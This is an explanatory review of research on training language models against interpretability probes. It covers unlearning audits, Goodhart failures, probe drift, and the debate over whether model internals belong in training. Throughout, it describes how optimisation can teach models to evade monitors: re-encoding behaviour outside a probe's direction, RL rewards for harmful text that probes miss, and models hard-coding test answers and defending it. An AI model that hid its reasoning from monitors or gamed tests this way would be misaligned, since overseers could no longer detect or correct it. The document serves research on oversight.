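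Rupa and Andy could make a stricter comparison with a toy transformer of 810,496 parameters, because they could also train a version of it that never memorised anything. They trained the memorising network to imitate the clean network's outputs. The probability it gave the memorised strings fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and the two networks had almost identical perplexity. But the probe's best accuracy was 0.922 on the imitating network and 0.661 on the clean one. So networks with nearly the same outputs can still differ considerably in what a probe reads from their hidden states.

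The clean network is an important control because a probe can succeed on information that a model never learned from the data in question. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) finds substantial probe accuracy even in a model that was never trained on the forgotten class, since features learned from other images are enough to distinguish it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe identifies a forgotten class 70% to 83% of the time from the hidden states of image classifiers that never give the right answer for that class. Such a result is evidence of retained information only to the extent that it exceeds the probe's accuracy on a model never trained on the class.

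### The probe that was always wrong

The table's 1.000 for PGA was originally 0.000, because the new probe put every held-out text in the wrong class at layer 6. An auditor who expects 0.5 when a probe can't detect the information might mistake 0.000 for even more thorough erasure. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, presented below-chance readings as erasure.

In the revised version, Rupa and Andy explain them as a reversal. Suppose memorised texts have a reading of 2 and paraphrases a reading of −2, and training swaps the two. A probe that calls positive readings "memorised" is now wrong every time, but the classes are as far apart as before, and anyone who flips the probe's sign is right every time. They therefore report the corrected accuracy

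max(a, 1 − a)

where a is the raw accuracy. A probe that gets 2 texts out of 10 right has a raw accuracy of 0.2 and a corrected accuracy of 0.8. A probe at 0.5 stays at 0.5. Elazar and Goldberg had already noted in 2018 that attackers below 50% are as informative as those above it.

The reversal appeared at every scale, though only weakly in Mistral-7B:

| | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
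| Toy transformer, layer 4 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 6, average of four runs | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 21 | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B, layers 24 and 28 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

The Pythia row and the 0.000 come from different scoring procedures. For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy removed two directions at run time without training the model.

This probe was fitted to the other six pairs after training, so if the two classes had merely swapped, it should have learned the new sign and classified the seventh pair correctly. A swap would fully explain the failure only if the probe had been fitted before training. For a probe fitted afterward to be wrong every time, each held-out pair must differ in the opposite direction from the pairs used for fitting.

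A classifier can score below chance even when there is no real difference between the classes. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens in brain imaging, where researchers use the same kind of test to look for differences between two conditions. In one example, the two conditions have identical sets of measurements, and the classifier still scores 0%.

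Suppose that in three pairs the memorised text's reading exceeds its paraphrase's by 2, 1 and −3, so the average difference is zero. Without the first pair, the other two average −1, so a probe fitted to them classifies the text with the lower reading as memorised and gets the first pair wrong. It also gets the second and third pairs wrong when each is left out, because the remaining differences average −0.5 and 1.5 respectively. In general, if n differences add up to zero, leaving out a difference δ makes the others average −δ/(n − 1), which has the opposite sign to δ.

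PGA trains the model to bring such differences to zero on all seven pairs, including the one that the probe later holds out. Once the average difference is close enough to zero, small remaining differences can make every test fail. Rupa and Andy do not discuss this possibility. If it is right, a raw accuracy of 0.000 reflects nearly equal means, the condition under which LEACE's theorem rules out linear classifiers. Flipping the sign would then recover the seven texts but would not help with an eighth.

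Corrected accuracy is 1.000 under both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. Testing the probe on memorised texts that PGA never trained on would distinguish them. Until someone does this, a reading far below chance is not evidence either that the information is gone or that all of it remains.

### What other probes recovered

Other kinds of probe are less exposed to this problem because PGA never trained against them. Rupa and Andy gave an attacker eight types of linear and non-linear classifier and let it average the hidden states over all tokens instead of using only the last token's. On the averaged states, a new logistic regression had a corrected accuracy of 0.914, 0.940 and 0.955 at layers 3 to 5, and the best classifier reached 0.979. So the alignment at the last token had not carried over to the other positions.

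They then applied the same loss to the averaged states. Logistic regression fell to between 0.548 and 0.568 at those layers, and suppression of recall rose to 4.84 nats, but performance on other text worsened by a further 0.324 nats. The best non-linear classifier still scored 0.789, 0.732 and 0.702, and at the last layer the reading returned to 0.929. Results improved where the loss and the attacker used the same average, much as INLP protects against the linear classifiers it was built to defeat.

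All these accuracies are hard to interpret with only seven texts. The correction never gives less than 0.5, so an uninformative probe averages more than that. If its result on each text is a coin flip, its corrected accuracy averages 0.656. In 12.5% of cases it gets at least six of the seven texts right or at least six wrong, and its corrected accuracy is then 0.857 or more.

Rupa and Andy also shuffled the labels many times and recorded the best logistic regression score across several layers each time. In 5% of shuffles, that score was 0.929 or higher. Most entries in the table's probe column, including the original model's, are exactly 0.929, and only PGA's 1.000 is higher. The 0.929 threshold is too strict for the table, where each score comes from one layer rather than the best of several. But the gaps between 0.857, 0.929 and 1.000 are one prediction each out of 14, too small to rank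 the methods. The best of eight classifiers on PGA's last-token states scored 0.896, compared with 0.955 for the original model, and that difference is also too small to show that PGA removed anything.

The test with 30 documents would have been much more informative, but Rupa and Andy used it only to confirm the signature in the original model.

#### Mistral-7B

The run on Mistral-7B, a model about 100 times larger, aligned five of its 32 layers and refitted the probe every 10 steps. Corrected accuracy at those layers fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714, about what an uninformative probe would give on such a small set of texts. Among the layers that the loss did not cover, the highest corrected accuracy was still 0.881.

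PGA suppressed recall by 2.63 nats in Mistral-7B and raised loss on other text by 0.72 nats. That is 3.6 nats of suppression for each nat of added loss, far below the 59.4 on Pythia-70M. The added loss roughly doubles perplexity, so Mistral-7B kept only about 49% of its capability by the measure used for Pythia-70M.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Fine-tuning can test, without a probe, whether a model has lost knowledge. If a little training on related material restores the seemingly forgotten knowledge, the model had not lost it.

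In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this to test an internal score called J-Access. They took models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then gone through unlearning, and asked them questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. At middle and later layers, a linear approximation of the rest of the network turns the hidden state into a ranking of possible tokens. The score is based on how often part of the author's name is in the top ten even though the model doesn't write it. They scale it so that 0 matches a model that never saw the authors and 1 matches the model before unlearning.

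Across 398 public models and eight unlearning methods, the median score was 0.69. It was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors, those with higher scores recovered more facts about other forgotten authors, and recovered them faster. The score did not predict which facts would return. When they trained models to minimise the score during unlearning, it fell but recovery increased, because the models had kept the knowledge in a form the score did not detect.

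Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, had more success by training against a stronger probe, a copy of the model's output layer retrained at each layer to generate the forgotten answers. It recovered information that linear probes had missed, including from models trained with RMU, on which Li and colleagues' probes had done only slightly better than chance. In one example, a model trained with NPO answered "2004" when asked the year of a party, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, "2005".

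PARS trains a model against such probes at several layers at once and keeps improving the probes as the model changes. On a benchmark of news articles, it was compared with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist attacks that fine-tune a model on text it was trained to forget. After 75 steps of this fine-tuning, the model trained with PARS reproduced 61% less of the text word for word than the model trained with SAM, and scored 19% lower on questions about the content.

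PARS and the J-Access experiment differ in benchmark, attack and loss, so we can't attribute their different results to a single cause. One likely factor is that PARS trains against probes that adapt and can write whole answers, whereas J-Access uses a fixed formula that covers a few tokens. But the 2018 adversary also adapted, and an attacker with the same architecture still outperformed it. The smaller gain on questions than on exact wording suggests that further training could recover some of the knowledge after PARS too.

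## Why can the measurement improve when the behaviour does not?

A measurement of hidden states is a proxy for the behaviour that people want to change. Proxies tend to fail when someone optimises them, which is known as Goodhart's law. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described this tendency in 1975.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

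*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect a measurement of hidden states.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a probe's score is the honesty of a response plus an unrelated error. Both are normally distributed around zero, with variances of 3 and 1 respectively. A response that scores 4 then has an expected honesty of 4 × 3/(3 + 1) = 3. Choosing the highest-scoring response selects partly for honesty and partly for error, so the real gain is smaller than the score suggests. With other kinds of error there may be no gain at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are, and that over-optimising the score can be useless or can harm the goal.

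Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where it was related to the goal. A probe fitted to hidden states with projections between −3 and 3 provides no evidence about a projection of 30. A loss that rewards projection without a cap still rewards 30 ten times as much as 3, even if the model writes gibberish at 30. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply.

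Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help anyone learn. In the earlier example with the hidden state (t + n, n), raising only the second entry likewise lowers the probe's reading without changing the entry that the later layers use.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Suppose a regulator approves any model that scores low on a published dishonesty probe. A developer who only wants approval can train for a low score and ignore honesty. The same failure can happen without a scheming developer, since models have sometimes learned to lower a monitor's score while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

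Choosing among finished responses can produce regressional and extremal failures. Backpropagating through the probe can also produce causal failures, because it intervenes on the hidden state.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a proxy reward model fails as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

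They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every response the same probability as the original model, and grows as the two differ. With d = √KL, the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n responses

R = d(α − β log d) in reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives 0.75 at d = 1, a peak of 1 at d = 2, and 0 again at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held at 60,000. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy.

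Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

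√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If the data set the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 35%. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks over-optimisation. Probes often learn from little data, as Wehner and Fritz's did, so they may tolerate only a little optimisation. But the formula concerns comparisons between answers, and it may not carry over to probes.

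All these reward models score only text, whereas training can also move the hidden states that a probe reads.

### A probe and a behaviour that point in different directions

Suppose a probe reads a hidden state h along w = (1, 0, 0), while the later layers produce an unwanted behaviour in proportion to v·h, with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two directions have a cosine of 0.6, so they are 53° apart. The model starts at h = (2, 1, 0):

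| | Hidden state | Probe's score, w·h | Behaviour, v·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Component along w removed | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour restored by a task loss | (0, 2.5, 0) | 0 | 2.0 |

Removing the component along w reduces the score to zero but leaves 40% of the behaviour. The probe loss is then at its minimum, so it provides no gradient for removing the rest. If a task loss still rewards the behaviour, training can restore all of it by raising the second entry, which the probe doesn't measure, to 2.5.

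*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reports a similar gap in real models. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which lacks built-in moderation. A probe for harmful text was the only safety signal. At each step the model wrote its own responses, and the loss for each token was

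max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. The loss is zero once z reaches −1. A second loss limited changes on harmless conversations. With a fixed probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and type of probe.

The angle between w and v may be large in practice. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of the same data, and the average cosine between pairs of probes was only 0.25. If each probe is one shared direction plus an independent error, its cosine with that direction is about √0.25 = 0.5, an angle of 60°.

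### When changing the behaviour is cheaper

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and tends to find a solution nearby. Whether it changes the behaviour or encodes the same behaviour differently therefore depends partly on which solution is closer to the starting model.

Suppose the task can be solved without the unwanted behaviour, as when a model that cheats on coding tests could write a correct program instead. From (0, 1, 0), keeping the full behaviour means raising the second entry by 1.5, while dropping the behaviour means lowering it by 1. Measured from the starting point (2, 1, 0), the squared distances are

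re-encode the behaviour: 2² + 1.5² = 6.25

drop the behaviour: 2² + 1² = 5

If we add the squared distance moved to any extra task loss, and T is the extra task loss of the desired solution, dropping the behaviour has a lower total when 5 + T < 6.25, or T < 1.25.

The cost of re-encoding has a general formula. Let c be the cosine between w and v, and s the score to remove. Removing s along w lowers the behaviour by cs. Restoring it along the perpendicular direction takes a movement of cs/√(1 − c²), so the total squared distance is

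s² + c²s²/(1 − c²) = s²/(1 − c²)

With s = 2 and c = 0.6, this gives 6.25 again. At c = 0.9 it rises to about 21, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Re-encoding is therefore hard when the probe reads nearly the same direction as the later layers.

A heavier penalty doesn't help here, since both solutions already score zero. Wehner and Fritz varied the weight of their toxicity penalty from 1 to 1,000, using three ways of combining ten probes. The share of toxic replies stayed between 32% and 42%, with no consistent trend, compared with 40% without a penalty. Their task loss trained the model to predict toxic comments, so T was high. Making the desired solution easier should help more. Wong and colleagues used easier problems in their improved design against sycophancy, though its other changes may account for some of the improvement.

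Distance between hidden states only roughly measures how hard a change is for training to make, because training changes the weights, not the hidden states directly. Training can also change v if it updates the layers above the probe. If those layers learn v = (0.6, 2, 0), the state (0, 1, 0) produces the full behaviour of 2.0 again without moving. Re-encoding is then easier than the formula suggests.

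### How loosely the measure and the target can be linked

So far v has been the same for every prompt. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that the best direction for a concept varies a lot between contexts. For 50 concepts in four models, they calculated the direction in each context that would most increase the probability of words associated with the concept. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction moved to another context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept, and less than 10% in early layers.

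Low alignment can reverse the effect. If v is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) in another context, the hidden state (2, 1, 0) produces a behaviour of −0.4. Removing the component along w raises it to 0.8, so the same training step that reduces the behaviour in one context increases it in another. But Shafran and Geva measured word probabilities, and a broad trait such as honesty may have a direction that varies less between contexts.

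Shafran and Geva also found that the output responds strongly to only about 1% of the directions in the residual stream. Restricting probes to these directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered accuracy at detecting concepts from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes may also make better training targets, but Shafran and Geva did not test this.

A measure of similarity between networks can also mislead. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders that translate one network's hidden states into another's in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. These autoencoders can be trained without matched examples using cycle consistency, which translates a state into the other network and back, then compares the result with the original. But a dictionary that swaps "cat" and "dog" in both directions passes this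 test perfectly, even though it always mistranslates both words.

In tests on vision networks, training on cycle consistency gave a translation score of 0.07, compared with 0.73 for training on matched examples and 0.14 without any alignment loss. The autoencoder trained to translate matched examples had the lowest cycle consistency, 0.12, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing among them by cycle consistency would have meant rejecting one of the best translators.

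Probe accuracy for a concept can also be high when little of the next-token loss's gradient falls along that concept's direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured this share of the gradient for 12 linguistic concepts during pretraining. For several concepts, the share peaked early and then declined while probe accuracy rose and levelled off.

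### Drift under ordinary training

Probes can also get worse when nobody trains against them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted probes for four safety-related properties to models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes. A probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision, and in 43% of cases after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Across all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

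Retrained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found stronger drift. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto restored them in all nine cases by fitting a linear map plus a constant, without labels, between the hidden states of the same inputs before and after training. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift.

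Even a new prompt can move hidden states enough to lower a probe's score. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the prompt used to fit it, but between 0.16 and 0.73 under prompts adapted by training. Padding of the same length also lowered the score, so some of the drop was unrelated to the prompt's content.

Drift doesn't always ruin a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes that were fitted on one model and still work in models distilled from it. A probe can tolerate some rotation. If the average states of two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), rotating both by 60° gives (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The old probe (1, 0) now gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which still separate the classes if there isn't much noise.

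Drift makes a falling score hard to interpret. A control run on the same data without the probe loss can show how much the score would have changed anyway.

### Safeguards

#### A frozen reference model

Prasad and colleagues read the probe on a frozen copy of the model. This removes the reward for re-encoding, but training can still reward text that the probe misjudges. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though their reward models stayed fixed.

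A probe on a frozen copy may also be unable to tell whether the trained model is lying or mistaken. The copy may represent whether a sentence is false, but it has no access to what the trained model has learned since the copy was made.

#### A penalty for leaving the original policy

Many reinforcement learning runs penalise the KL divergence between the current policy (the model viewed as a rule for choosing responses) and the original one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty acted like early stopping. The run settled at an earlier point on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that the penalty limits the damage a wrong proxy can do but doesn't correct the proxy.

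Training can also move the reference point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference to the current model at intervals worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually. The paper argues that this works because each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is still reliable.

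The penalty has another weakness when the probe is on the trained model. KL divergence compares outputs, so the penalty increases when the model drops the behaviour but not when it moves from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 2.5, 0), which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Applying the penalty to prompts where the behaviour should change therefore favours re-encoding the behaviour over dropping it. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers avoided this by applying the penalty only to harmless conversations.

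#### Simple probes

A linear probe has fewer quirks for training to exploit than a complex one, but it also doesn't measure as many directions in the hidden states. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fixed probes failed whether they were linear or non-linear.

Using several probes at once worked better than using one when the researchers kept refitting them. They trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. In the two-direction example, a second probe that read the second entry would detect the re-encoded behaviour at (0, 2.5, 0). But using more probes isn't enough by itself, since Wehner and Fritz's ten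 fixed probes reduced toxicity no more than one did.

#### Held-out and retrained probes

Held-out and retrained probes don't prevent a failure, but they can help to diagnose one:

| Held-out probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The property is still readable in roughly the same way |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information has moved, through drift or re-encoding |
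| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information is gone, or this kind of probe can't read it |

An AUC far below 0.5 is a separate case, as the sign reversals in probe-geometry alignment showed. None of these results settles whether the behaviour changed, so the behaviour still needs to be tested.

AUC can also stay almost the same when a monitor becomes less reliable in use. Wehner and Fritz suggest that their toxicity penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text but kept their order. AUC depends only on that order, so it barely changed. A monitor with a fixed threshold would still have missed more toxic text until someone reset the threshold.

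The probe used to check the result has to be independent of training. Dingeto trained a small language model together with linear classifiers that predicted which of 512 words were present, to keep that information readable. The classifiers' loss fell, but a new probe could not detect which words were present. Most of the words were rare, and the classifiers had learned to predict "absent" every time. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed the problem, and new probes then reached an AUC of at least 0.97.

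#### Refitting during training

Refitting the probe as the model changes addresses the problem more directly. If training has moved the hidden state to (0, 1, 0), a new probe can detect the remaining behaviour in the second entry, and the penalty applies again. A model that re-encodes the behaviour has to do so again after each refit to avoid the penalty, whereas a model that drops the behaviour avoids it under later probes too.

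In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitting the probes after every update greatly reduced harmfulness, and scores on general ability stayed close to the original model's. Removing the direction for refusal raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 model from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by at most 0.07.

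At most 1% of the replies were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas as a "bomb dish". The probe loss specifies which hidden states to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

Refitting the probe could also make a property harder to read. If some encoding of the property is undetectable by any linear probe, repeated refitting pushes the model towards it. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, which kept learning during training, reduced how well a new classifier could recover an author's race. In the 2026 experiments, however, new linear probes for harmfulness had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, within 0.03 of the original models', and those for dishonesty reached 0.98 to 0.99.

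One likely reason is that the loss applied to the model's own responses, while the researchers refitted the probes on a fixed set of labelled texts. A model can satisfy this loss by writing harmless text, without changing how it represents harmful text written by others. The high AUCs are also limited evidence, because they were measured on labelled texts of the same kind rather than on the trained model's own bad responses. Longer training could also erode more of the signal the probes detect. Once refitting is part of training, a retrained probe of the same kind is no longer an independent check, because the model has already trained against a long series of them.

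## Should model internals be used in training at all?

In most experiments so far, researchers could check the result against something outside the hidden states, such as by running code the model wrote. A company that trains a capable model against a dishonesty probe may have no such check, and the training could make the probe itself unreliable as one. Some researchers conclude that developers should never train on a model's internals. Others would allow it under certain conditions, or want more experiments before deciding.

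### The case for leaving internals alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the basic objection in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes his conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

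In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the objection into a rule that developers should train a model only on its output. They can use interpretability techniques to analyse how the model produced that output, but he calls training on the findings "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that it teaches the model to hide its reasoning from those techniques, so developers can no longer see it when they most need to.

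One argument for training on outputs but not on hidden states is that hidden states come earlier in the chain of causes. If training on outputs teaches a model to misbehave only where nobody looks, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) may still show signs of this, and if it doesn't, the hidden states may. But if training has removed those signs from the hidden states too, there is no earlier stage left to check. On this view, interpretability should remain a test set, meaning data kept out of training so that it gives a fair measure of the result.

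Training on a detector can make passing it weaker evidence that a model is honest, even if the training makes some models honest. In a made-up example, suppose 20 of every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the developer uses the detector only as a test, 2 deceptive and 76 honest models pass, so 2.6% of the passing models are deceptive. Now suppose the developer trains on the detector until every model passes, and this makes half of the deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade detection. The number of deceptive models falls from 20 to 10, but all 100 models pass, so 10% of the passing models are deceptive.

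In this example, saving the detector for testing is better than training on it only if the developer rejects the models it flags. A developer who would release flagged models anyway ends up with 20% deceptive models if the detector is used for testing, compared with 10% if it is used in training.

### The case for finding out

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 against a blanket ban on using model internals in training. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, it's fine to optimise a proxy based on behaviour and bad to optimise one based on the chain of thought, while hardly anyone optimises one based on hidden states. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat the three differently, and thinks whether to train on hidden states depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

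He also thinks hidden states could help specify things that outputs can't. We might want a model to behave well for the right reasons, not just because it has noticed someone is watching. Two models can give identical answers and still differ in this respect.

Interpretability also includes many tools, which may not all fail at once. Training might defeat a linear probe but not a non-linear one, or defeat both but not activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. A probe for one concept might fail while probes for others still work. Nanda allows that every tool may turn out to be fragile, but he doesn't want to abandon a promising field because of an untested assumption.

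He is fairly optimistic about methods that influence how a model generalises when it has an easy, desirable alternative, which is the easiest-solution argument from the previous section. He is more concerned about refitting a probe throughout training, which he expects to be tempting because it makes the training more effective. He thinks it could produce a model on which new probes fail, though new probes still worked well in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments.

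He speculates that the purpose of the training matters too. Teaching a model to write code without needless error handling, or to adapt to a user's culture, should do less harm to later audits than teaching it not to deceive.

Critics replied that training on internals is not comparable to training on behaviour, because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the internals. One critic also expected laboratories to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved that it causes concealment. If a probe appeared to eliminate reward hacking, for example, developers might use it without an independent detector to confirm the result. Nanda agrees that measuring the danger is a priority, and says that any outside group could test for concealment. But he thinks such a test would also have to show that the tool was useful before training broke it.

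Much of this disagreement is about deployment. An experiment on an open model changes only that copy of the weights and can't spoil an audit of another company's model. The risk from research is that developers will adopt a successful method for models they have no other way to check.

### Separate measures for training and testing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has proposed a rule that permits some training on internals. Under this rule, according to a July 2026 review of the evidence, developers may train on a measure of alignment as long as they evaluate the model with other measures and don't train on those or anything remotely similar.

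It is hard to say what counts as similar. Two measures may have the same blind spots, or they may both get worse when training optimises one of them. We can extend the earlier example with a second detector that has the same error rates:

| How the developer uses the two detectors | Models that pass, out of 100 | Share of these that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with both | 72.4 | 0.3% |
| Trains on one, tests with a second that fails independently | 86.5 | 1.2% |
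| Trains on one, tests with a second that has the same blind spots | 95.5 | 10.5% |

Testing with both detectors is the safest option, but it rejects more than a quarter of the models, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Training on one detector and testing with a second, independent one is a reasonable compromise. If both detectors miss the same cases, though, the second test is useless, and a high pass rate would be mistaken for success.

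*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, provides some evidence on this. Models wrote Python functions while they could see the test case, so they could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. Before reinforcement learning, deception probes fitted to other kinds of text had an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, even though the reward had not included a probe. Probes fitted after the training also did badly. The models also became more likely to defend hard-coding, from 10–40% of responses to 45–65%, so they may have stopped representing it as deceptive. However, a new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding detected it perfectly.

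Fitting such a replacement may require labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which an auditor looking for unknown problems doesn't have.

Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase this drift. When the probe penalty and the KL penalty were both strong enough, all four models learned honest solutions and passed the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. Gupta and Jenner got a worse result in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so that part came from changes in the hidden states. Their test was much harsher because the reward left no honest way to score well. Probes that score each token separately were vulnerable to evasion, while probes that take the highest score over all tokens, or combine the tokens with attention,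 were robust.

The July review concludes that training on probes is safer than training on a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Researchers can fit extra probes to other data and layers, or fit new ones afterwards. If training drives reasoning out of the chain of thought, no monitor of the text can recover it. People also read chains of thought directly, so they lose more when the text becomes misleading. The test-set argument supports the opposite preference, on the grounds that hidden states are the last place to look after the text has failed. The answer depends on how often a new probe can recover what training has hidden. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes did so only with examples from the same task.

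### A reward that can't change the beliefs it reads

Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts the objection for current language models but not for every possible design. His example is human compassion. People can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even though they don't see or hear it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to the brain's own beliefs, which is a form of training on internals.

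In his simplified picture, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and trains them differently. Beliefs change to predict the world better. Desires are weights that give each thought or plan a score, and reward changes only these weights.

For example, suppose the belief side represents a plan as b = (1, 1), where the first entry means that the plan is deceptive and the second that it will succeed. With desire weights w = (0.5, 1), the plan's score is w·b = 1.5. A detector reads the first entry and lowers the reward, and training changes the weights to (−2, 1). The score falls to −1, so the system rejects the plan. Training on the reward could not change b, so its first entry is still 1 and the detector still works. In a language model, the same weights both represent plans and score them, so training could have lowered the first entry instead.

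A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested copying this separation with gradient routing, a method that confines certain updates to certain weights. But it isn't clear that a language model has weights for desires alone, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable.

Byrnes later conceded that the reward could still teach a system to evade the detector. The system might already have two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which sets off the detector. Training on prediction won't favour the undetected plan, and the reward won't directly create such a plan if none exists. But if the system happens to try one, the reward will make it more common. Partly successful evasions could also earn some reward and lead to better ones. The frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used has a similar strength and weakness.

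He doesn't think human compassion is especially robust either. He says the approach might not work at all, but defends it as a research direction that isn't obviously doomed.

### The argument over Goodfire

The dispute became more heated in February 2026, when Goodfire announced $150 million in funding at a $1.25 billion valuation. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, described a plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example.

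McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches both. A sparse autoencoder can split the gradient into features with readable labels, so a developer could in principle keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate component fails, because the model still learns the pirate talk in another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, and he describes their principle as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients).

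McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool it, and he calls the worry about no longer being able to use interpretability as a test set "a real tension". Like Kokotajlo, he would separate the tools used for training from those used for auditing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would suit this. An audit before release can use slower and more thorough methods, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model. He acknowledges that these tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent they can be. He also describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

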